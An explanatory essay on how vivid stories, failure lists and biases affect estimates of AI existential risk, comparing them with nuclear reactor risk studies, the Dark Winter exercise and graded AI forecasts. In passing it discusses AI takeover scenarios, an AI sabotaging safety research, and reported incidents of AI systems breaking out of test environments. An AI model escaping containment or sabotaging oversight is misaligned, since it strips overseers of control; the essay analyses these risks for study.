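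People in the AI debate sometimes treat difficulty imagining an outcome as evidence that it is unlikely. Lifland did this with the hopeful ending his team couldn't write, and the superforecasters apparently did it when they couldn't imagine how AI would become a threat. How much such difficulty means depends on how likely the person was to think of a way the outcome could happen, if there was one. A locksmith who can't think of a way into a safe has much better evidence that it is secure than a passer-by who can't. Forecasters trying to think of a superintelligence's options are probably more like the passer-by, as are writers trying to work out how governments would behave in an unprecedented crisis.

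### Good stories and dull ones

Most people have come across far more accounts of the future in films and novels than in research papers. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that this could produce a *good-story bias*: if fiction shapes people's sense of what is realistic, they will overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that are fun to watch and underestimate that of dull ones. He pointed out that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and with no successor. A film in which heroes defeat an army of robots is much more entertaining, so that outcome feels more familiar, even if sudden extinction is much more likely.

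Bostrom thought that correcting for a love of drama might raise estimates of existential risk, because the dramatic scenarios in fiction usually include a fight that humanity wins. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an AI uprising that people defeat, 2% to an AI that kills everyone before they can respond, and 88% to a future with neither. If the person decides that films have inflated their estimate for the uprising by 4 points and moves those points to the sudden killing, their estimate of extinction risk rises from 2% to 6%.

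But many dull futures are good, such as gradual adaptation by courts, insurers and employers, and moving the 4 points to those would leave the risk of extinction at 2%. If films have also made the sudden killing seem more likely than it is, correcting for that would lower the risk. Bostrom said only that the correction would *possibly* increase the total, and his argument doesn't establish how to divide the probability among the dull alternatives.

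Bostrom's argument is more useful for comparing failure stories. He thought it extremely unlikely that roughly human-level robots would exterminate humanity in a conventional war, although this story was common in the media. AI 2027's "Race" ending avoids it, since the AI wins without a war. But the ending still has a rivalry between two superpowers, a theft, a leaked memo and a close vote, and a reader who enjoys these may overestimate its probability. A slow loss of human influence with no villain and no turning point would make a less entertaining story, so Bostrom's correction would shift some probability towards it.

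Vividness can also affect how much people will pay for protection. Yudkowsky describes a 1993 experiment in which business students due to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $7.44 for cover on the whole trip. A separate group answered each question, so no student contradicted themselves. The pattern still resembles the conjunction error, because insurance for the whole trip also covers the flight home. Yudkowsky suspected that people would also pay more to prevent one alarming kind of attack than for a general defence against every attacker.

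Detailed stories can also make people feel too safe. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an assurance that a UN commission will develop a dangerous technology first, stop it from spreading, and build a defence against every possible misuse. The details make this sound well thought out, but each is another thing that has to go right. A detailed story about AI going well could therefore mislead readers about the risk in the same way as one about AI going wrong.

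### Why people may underestimate the danger

Yudkowsky thought availability would lead people to underestimate the risk of human extinction, since no one has experienced one. He drew on research about floods. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily, and tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees prevent small floods, so people take fewer precautions and build in more dangerous places. Rare large floods then do so much damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

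Similarly, if companies repeatedly contain minor AI incidents, people may come to see a minor incident as the worst AI can do. But AI catastrophes are a staple of popular fiction, whereas few people watch films about floods larger than any they have lived through. These vivid stories push estimates of AI risk up, while having no memories of a real AI catastrophe pushes them down, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

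Yudkowsky also cites evidence that people underestimate disjunctions. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

which is higher than most people would guess. This bias would make someone who looks over a whole list of failure stories and gives a single total answer too low. It would not affect someone who gives each story its own probability and combines them correctly.

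The people building AI may have further reasons to underestimate its dangers. Andrew Critch wrote *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* as part of a 2018 research agenda, then removed it because a prospective coauthor worried that AI researchers would not know enough cognitive science to follow it. Critch tried to include only biases that had held up when other psychologists tested them, and explained how each might affect a development team.

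| Bias | How it could affect AI developers |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control: people overestimate their influence over events | They fail to notice that they could not stop a system once they had released it |
| Escalation of commitment: people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it | They keep trying to fix a dangerous design when they should abandon it |
| Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often | They trust a system because they have worked with it for months |
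| Optimism bias: people think they are less at risk than others are | They believe that other companies' systems are the dangerous ones |
| Scope insensitivity: people's reactions barely change with the size of the harm | They misjudge the importance of a very large disaster, in either direction |

Critch's list of biases is selective, as lists of failure stories are. Four of the five biases make developers too confident, and Critch left out biases that might make people too fearful because exaggerated fear did not seem to be holding AI development back. That is a sensible way to choose warnings for developers, but the resulting list can't show that people in general underestimate the risk.

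The experiments on optimism bias studied personal misfortunes, such as divorce and car accidents, rather than existential risks. Critch argued that the bias applies to AI risk because a catastrophe would kill the developers too. Bostrom reviewed similar findings, including a survey in which 94% of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, but he warned that even solid evidence of bias about personal risks would not transfer straightforwardly to existential ones. Still, a company that compares its own safety with its competitors' is making much the same judgment as the sociologists.

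Describing how a task could go badly may not reduce this overconfidence. In 2000, Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues published five experiments on how people predict when they will finish a task. People usually expect to finish earlier than they do, so the researchers asked some participants to describe ways the work could go badly before making a prediction. These pessimistic scenarios did not change the predictions or their accuracy. Participants rated them as less plausible than optimistic scenarios, and ignored them even when the researchers made them more plausible. But participants did consider pessimistic scenarios when predicting how long someone else would take.

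The people in these experiments were thinking about everyday tasks, and missing a deadline is very different from causing a catastrophe. If the pattern holds for AI, the same failure story would affect the engineers whose project it describes less than it would affect outsiders. A company could ask its staff to write pages of frightening scenarios, find that their risk estimates had hardly moved, and wrongly conclude that the staff had considered the scenarios and found them unconvincing.

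### Experiments with AI stories and arguments

A few researchers have tested how people respond to warnings about AI. The largest experiments are in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online studies with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

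Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in their first study and 0.25 in their third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. In the third study, they also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That increase was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of effects they tested.

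The wording of the question makes these figures hard to relate to P(doom). People judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can become surer that AI could destroy humanity without thinking it more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and added a separate question about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years. But their article reports how the headlines affected those answers only for present-day harms, and the effect was inconsistent. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few headlines can slightly change what people think AI could do, but they reveal little about how much headlines change people's estimates of the probability that AI will do it.

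Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. They found no consistent sign that it does. In one study, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this did not happen in the next study. In every group, people thought present-day harms were more likely than existential ones.

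A much smaller study measured probabilities directly. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, some 20 points wide. 61% of these respondents chose the same range both times.

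| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds most, which could mean that vivid arguments sway people who have nothing to compare them with, or that newcomers had more to learn. The fall among experts came from two people. The study had no control group, the speaker was one of its authors, and people who have just listened to a warning may feel some pressure to sound worried. The audience had also chosen to attend an event based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees became more confident as well, which could reflect better understanding or only a more persuasive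 picture of the future.

To isolate the effect of vividness, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same argument as a dramatic story and as a plain summary. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant and varied the subject, and the Harvard event combined a speaker, arguments and objections, so neither made this comparison.

Experts' worries may also depend partly on what comes to mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, asking which three of 24 kinds of AI risk concerned them most over the next five years and how severe the risks in their own fields were. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top of both rankings, but overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. The study suggests that some risks may be more noticeable to people outside the relevant field. Overreliance isn't dramatic,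 but experts can see it every day, so availability could increase concern about familiar problems as well as dramatic ones. The experts may also have had good reasons for concern that the severity scale did not measure.

### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

Some critics think science fiction has distorted the debate about AI risk. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that novelists such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke inspired generations of engineers, and that fiction can make a concept seem established whether or not it is valid. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* was milder, saying that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

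Other critics go further and treat an idea's origins as a reason to dismiss it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article that described existential risk from AI as purely hypothetical and "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Even if the idea did come from there, it could still be true. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, the year before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard is a convenient example because the bomb was eventually built, and many inventions in novels never will be. But anyone who dismissed the chain reaction because it resembled something in a novel would have been wrong.

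A story's origin affects how much its popularity counts as evidence. Writers would make films about rebellious machines whether the real danger was large or small, because machines make good villains. The number of such films is therefore almost no evidence about the size of the risk, and people should discount any feeling that an AI takeover is likely because it seems familiar, or unlikely because it sounds like a film.

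Fiction can also supply unexamined assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many linked loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or other human qualities. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. A story that depends on AI having such qualities is much weaker than one that doesn't, such as Bostrom's example of a machine that destroys the solar system to finish a calculation. The review covered only papers in two academic databases. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so the review may have missed some of the best and worst arguments.

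Grba also objects, on grounds unrelated to fiction, that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its purpose. Bensinger would answer that it doesn't need to, because gaining resources and removing threats would help it with almost any goal. Settling that disagreement requires evidence about how AI systems behave, and novels about robots don't make that evidence stronger or weaker.

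## How past lists of failures compared with what happened

Experiments can show that a list or a story changes people's estimates of AI risk, but not whether the new estimates are more accurate. Nuclear power allows a test of accuracy, because engineers listed the ways a reactor could fail, calculated a probability from the list, and then ran reactors for decades.

### A list of reactor accidents

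The best-known list is in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Kaplan and Garrick later answered the study's critics by proposing a catch-all. About 60 people worked on the study over three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. American commercial reactors had by then run for a combined total of about 200 years. None had melted its fuel, so the team had no such accidents to count.

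They estimated the probability from the rates of smaller failures instead. An *event tree* starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to its possible causes, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. Engineers knew roughly how often valves and pumps fail, so they could estimate how often a system would fail even if it never had. If a pipe burst once in 1,000 reactor-years, for example, and emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, that sequence would melt the fuel once in 100,000 reactor-years.

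Rasmussen's team screened thousands of sequences, kept those that contributed most to the total, and combined their probabilities. The result was one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. The team admitted that it couldn't prove the list was complete, but thought it was unlikely to have missed an accident that would significantly change the result. One reason was that a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and physicists know what can melt it. Lists of AI catastrophes have no comparable event that every scenario requires.

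### Errors in both directions

The study caused a long controversy, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of event and fault trees as a method. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, which the team put at a factor of five in either direction.

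They wrote that no tree can include everything, so the important thing is to show that the missing sequences add little to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk. Nobody had found such an omission since 1975, but some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others thought that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could justify such confidence about such a complicated machine.

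Later work found an omission about as large as the reviewers had in mind. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes a French study from around 1990 of reactors that were shut down or running at low power. Under some conditions, the chance of core damage was comparable to that at full power, so counting only full-power accidents could miss about half the risk.

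Other features of the 1975 estimate pushed it up.

| Feature of the estimate | Likely effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Little weight on fires and earthquakes | Too low |
| Weak treatment of single causes that disable several systems at once | Too low |
| No allowance for accidents at low power or during shutdown | Too low |
| No credit for operators who improvise during an accident | Too high |
| Cautious values for uncertain quantities, in line with regulators' habits | Too high |
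| "Smoothing", which added probability to rare kinds of release | Too high |

A single accident can expose errors of both kinds. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment, but operators found another way to keep the core covered with water. Rasmussen's team had given fires too little attention and had not allowed for the kind of improvisation that saved the reactor.

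The smoothing shows why errors that exaggerate a risk may survive longer than errors that understate it. The team sorted releases of radioactivity into categories by size, then added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. This raised the total only slightly, but Lewis and colleagues called it "plain wrong" and remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. People who list AI failures for an audience already worried about AI may face similarly uneven criticism.

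EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed that the direction of the error was unknown. It argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the results were most likely too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

The NRC sided with the reviewers. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. According to that summary, which was addressed to the public, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. The commission still supported wider use of the method, mainly for comparing one kind of accident or one design with another, which is less sensitive to errors that affect both sides equally.

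### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity reached the public.

American power reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. If the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of a melted core in the first 400 reactor-years was only about 2%. A melted core that early is a reason to suspect the rate was too low, but one accident can't show by how much.

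People had imagined this kind of accident before it happened. Lewis and colleagues noted in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had found small leaks and human error to be important sources of risk, and complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect this. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island also described a similar incident in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The same kind of valve stuck open, and operators interfered with the emergency cooling there too. The reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. The manufacturer and the NRC disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions.

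Listing the danger did not prevent it in this case, but it did help elsewhere. The study identified a problem with a type of valve as the largest source of risk in one kind of reactor, and by 1978 operators had dealt with it in the reactors concerned. Such repairs also make the list's accuracy harder to judge, because they may prevent the failures it predicted.

After Three Mile Island, Congressman Morris Udall asked what probability the 1975 methods would have given to the events at Davis-Besse before they happened. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, replied that calculating the probability of a sequence in retrospect is "ill-defined". The probability depends on how much detail the description includes. "A valve sticks and operators respond badly" is far more probable than a valve sticking on 24 September 1977, at 9% power, with the leak closed off after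 20 minutes and every other detail as it happened. A critic can therefore make almost any list of failures look bad by asking how probable the exact accident was according to that list.

### Predicted accidents and actual ones

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Siu and colleagues at the NRC compared predicted rates of *core damage* with the record. Core damage is a slightly broader category than a melted core.

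| Basis of the estimate | Core damage, one accident per | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 (melted core) | 20,000 reactor-years | 4,000 to 100,000 |
| Recent risk studies of American plants, average | 20,000 | 10,000 to 250,000, depending on the plant |
| American record: one accident in 3,840 reactor-years | 3,840 | 1,250 to 100,000 |
| World record: six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years | 2,600 | 1,400 to 5,000 |

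The worldwide record suggests that the 1975 study's accident rate was too low. At that rate, we would expect about 0.8 accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, but there were six. Three of them were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled several reactors. Even if we count those three as one, the chance of four or more accidents at the study's rate would be under 1%.

However, Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and the world total includes Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor with a very different design. Siu and colleagues object to treating all reactors as interchangeable, and note that many plants have changed since their early years. The published estimates they compare range from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500, depending largely on which reactors and accidents are counted. The fairest test of the 1975 study is the American record, for which its predicted rate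 gives 0.19 expected accidents and a 17% chance of at least one. The American record suggests a rate about five times as high as predicted, but it doesn't rule out the prediction.

Siu and colleagues also found that recent studies of American plants, combined, give almost exactly the 1975 rate. They call the similarity largely coincidental. The recent figures include fires, floods and earthquakes, for which the 1975 team gave no separate estimates. If those hazards make up half of today's total, the estimated rate from the causes covered both then and now must have halved. Some of that reduction came from safer plants and some from better modelling. For instance, Siu and colleagues mention that experts' early guesses about how often accidents begin were higher than later statistics.

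A list can leave out important causes and still give a reasonable total, as with the imaginary person whose inflated judgments offset a missing catch-all. This should not reassure anyone who lists AI catastrophes. Nuclear engineers could discover both kinds of error because they had thousands of reactor-years of experience, records for individual parts, and accidents that people survived and could investigate. Even so, the risk studies of the 1980s typically gave ranges spanning a factor of ten or more, and those ranges did not account for sabotage, ageing equipment, or accidents nobody had thought of.

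### The smallpox exercise

A single pessimistic assumption can change a scenario's outcome more than everything left off a list of possible failures. In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other organisations ran *Dark Winter*, an exercise simulating a terrorist release of smallpox in three American states. The designers assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each infected person would pass the disease to ten others. After three rounds of transmission, there would be 3 million new cases, and about a third of the patients would die.

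The transmission rate mattered so much because it applied in every round.

| People infected by each patient | New cases after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 375,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 24,000 |

Historical evidence suggested a lower rate than Dark Winter assumed. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed past outbreaks in 2001 and found that each patient had infected fewer than two others on average. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, writing in *Nature* the same year, estimated that each patient infected between about 3.5 and 6 others before health workers brought an outbreak under control. At a rate of 5, Dark Winter would have had an eighth as many new cases in its last round.

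The designers chose ten because Americans had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972 and because, in some European outbreaks, a traveller had infected ten or more people before doctors recognised the disease. Those outbreaks are useful for testing whether officials could cope with a very bad situation, but they are a poor guide to the typical rate because the designers picked them for their resemblance to the exercise's scenario. Using the same rate for every round of infection is also pessimistic, since people avoid infection and health workers trace and vaccinate contacts once they know about an outbreak.

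Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly learned of Dark Winter in September 2001. By the end of 2002 the government had arranged to buy enough vaccine for every American, and President George W. Bush had announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million military personnel and a similar number of health workers. Fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers took part in the first year. The vaccine carried a small risk of serious side effects, including inflammation of the heart. The exercise probably influenced these decisions, but so did the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 and fears about Iraq, and we can't separate their effects.

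Dark Winter's designers gave no probability for a smallpox attack, so the lack of one in the United States since then doesn't show that they overstated the chance. The exercise probably did exaggerate how bad an attack would be. AI stories contain similar multipliers, such as how much faster research goes once AI does it. A writer who chooses a high value for each can turn a setback into a catastrophe without adding an event to the story.

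### How AI 2027's early predictions turned out

People can't check AI catastrophe stories against an accident record, but they can check the early steps in some of them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a pace, where 50% means that progress was half as fast as in the story.

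*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* combines the results by category and reports that progress was 58 to 66% as fast as predicted. It also averages the individual predictions, which gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but describes this as a worse measure. One of the larger misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but progress was much slower.

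In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they shifted the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The results fit Harms's suspicion that a story with too few surprises will show AI developing too fast. But the grades are uncertain. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the scenario's authors said the grade for its forecast of how much AI would speed up programmers was arguably too harsh. The authors had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, before the nonprofit METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Progress during the year looked better when measured from a lower starting point. A commenter also posted an estimate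 from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which put the pace at 70% in March 2026. The grades cover only 2025, so they can't show whether progress caught up with the story later.

The authors graded their own work, but this is less of a problem because they did not give themselves top marks. They also published a spreadsheet of every prediction so that others could check the grades.

Other people scored different AI forecasts in 2026, with mixed results. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, three were on track in mid-2026, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among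 its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025.

These totals are hard to interpret without probabilities. A forecaster who is right 48% of the time has done badly if the predicted events were nearly certain, but very well if each had a 10% chance. The totals also depend on which predictions people choose to make, so someone could improve their total by predicting only obvious things.

### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

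The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better comparison because all participants gave probabilities for the same questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

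Both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
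|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One unexpectedly fast improvement in language models would affect all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. It was still a large surprise, and the experts anticipated it somewhat better.

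The superforecasters were also much less worried about extinction. Their median probability that AI would cause it by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. So the less worried group underestimated AI progress most, while AI 2027, which is very pessimistic about AI risk, overestimated it. We would expect both errors if people who predict faster AI progress also tend to see more risk. But the forecasts covered different years and measured different things, so we can't conclude that the truth about extinction lies somewhere between the two groups.

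### Why the pace of progress is a poor test

A forecast of catastrophe combines several judgments, and test scores bear mainly on one of them. In a simple version,

P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | very powerful AI)

Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance of powerful AI arriving this century. One thinks it would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 1%, so their estimates of the risk are 30% and 0.6%. After seeing rapid progress, both raise their chance of powerful AI to 90%, and their risk estimates rise to 45% and 0.9%. They have corrected the same mistake about the pace of progress, but one estimate is still 50 times the other.

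The effect can be limited. Carlsmith's estimate rests on six premises, the first being that highly capable AI becomes possible and affordable. Raising that premise from 65% to 100% and leaving the other five unchanged raises his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. The superforecasters' estimate might need a larger correction. If their 0.38% assumed only a 10% chance of powerful AI, certainty that it was coming would raise their estimate to 3.8%, slightly above the experts'. We don't know what they assumed, so the correction could be much smaller.

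The pace of AI progress can also affect the second probability. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and new laws, so if AI develops more slowly than in AI 2027, people may have a better chance of avoiding its "Race" ending. But accurately forecasting a mathematics score is not evidence that a forecaster knows how much the extra time would help.

Predictions about how AI will behave and how people will respond would be more informative than predictions about test scores. Forecasters could give probabilities that a company will catch one of its systems sabotaging safety research, or that a government will make a company withdraw a dangerous model. The incidents in July 2026, when AI systems broke out of their test environments, bear more directly on loss of control than any test score does. Even a good record on such questions wouldn't show that forecasters can judge whether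 AI could defeat humanity, since a system that escapes from a test environment is still very far from being able to do that.

### Whether governments should use the probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, think the lack of a record is a good reason for governments to ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of AI that might end humanity. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third way is to rely on forecasters' judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should trust only if forecasters have shown skill at this kind of question.

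Such skill is very hard to show when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. A record with no disasters therefore favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Good scores on ordinary questions don't help much either, because someone who can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance may still be unable to tell 1% from 0.01%.

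Narayanan and Kapoor worry that putting a number on speculation makes it look like measurement. The history of the *Reactor Safety Study* supports them. Its calculation was very uncertain even though it used data on real pumps and valves, but the executive summary turned it into a comparison with the risk from meteorites, and the NRC later had to disown the summary.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that giving probabilities makes people accountable, since others can track whose forecasts about AI turn out well. She thinks probabilities should complement scenario planning and other methods, not replace them. Her argument about accountability is good for forecasts of AI progress but weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody can check the result.

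A stronger reply is that governments have to judge the risk even if they don't write down a number. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay appeared, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would make matters worse. Englander added that this doesn't make restrictions a good idea.

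The judgment hidden in a decision is easy to calculate in simple cases. Suppose a safety law would cost 0.1% as much as an existential catastrophe and would prevent one catastrophe in ten. It is worth having if

P(catastrophe) × 10% > 0.1%

which means a probability above 1%. Someone who accepts those figures but opposes the law because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%, whether or not they ever say so. The cost and the effect of the law are also guesses, so the calculation doesn't produce a reliable decision. It does show which beliefs the decision depends on, and other people can then challenge them.

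Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that governments choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels, including very low ones. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, develops this into a case for *resilience*, meaning defences and institutions that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. If they are right, stories about a sudden takeover leave out gradual adaptation, a likely way to succeed. If AI improves much faster than institutions can respond, their approach is less safe than it sounds.

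In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and some AI 2027 authors published a list of points they agreed on, including that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more transparency from AI companies. They did not need to agree on P(doom) to support those policies. A long pause in AI development is a harder case because it would have major downsides, which could easily be worth accepting if the risk is one in five but not if it is one in a million.

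## How scenario planners guard against one-sided futures

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that work at many levels of risk. *Scenario planning* is one way to compare policies without first agreeing on P(doom). Planners describe a few contrasting futures and check how a policy or an investment would do in each. The RAND Corporation, the US military and the French government began using it in the 1950s. By 1981, 38% of America's thousand largest companies said they used it, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

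### The futures that managers ignored

Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous, and its scenarios are usually credited with helping the company respond to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) report in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that one of Shell's early scenarios anticipated that prices would triple, but a small group of planners in London had written it without involving enough senior managers, and the company ignored it. Later scenarios were perhaps less far-sighted but had much more influence, because senior managers took more responsibility for them.

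Pierre Wack, who led this work at Shell, came to think that scenarios were useful only if they changed managers' assumptions about how the world works. He separated uncertainties from developments that were already bound to happen. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges makes a flood downstream almost certain a few days later, so the flood belongs in every scenario. For AI, the computer chips already delivered would belong in every scenario, while success in aligning AI would vary.

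Shell's planners imagined the right danger in their oil scenario, but this doesn't show that they could judge its probability, because anyone who writes several very different futures has a fair chance that one will resemble what happens.

People can also reject futures they dislike. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside its leadership wrote three futures that took account of growing commercial and foreign space programmes. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's futures and wrote their own, which kept to the centre's traditional assumptions. Private companies have since carried astronauts into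 orbit. The rejected ideas did influence the centre later, but the episode shows that planners can easily satisfy a rule requiring several futures by writing several versions of the same one.

### The working rules

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) combines existing definitions to define a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future that includes forces outside the planner's control. Most of the other rules in scenario planning are meant to stop planners from choosing a favourite scenario.

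| Rule | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Write several contrasting futures | Overconfidence in a single forecast |
| Build them from outside forces | Writing down hopes or fears |
| Avoid a set of best, worst and middle cases | Treating the middle case as the forecast |
| Attach no probabilities | Ignoring every future except the likeliest |
| Include people who think differently | Assumptions that everyone in the group shares |
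| Test each plan in every future | Designing a plan for one future only |

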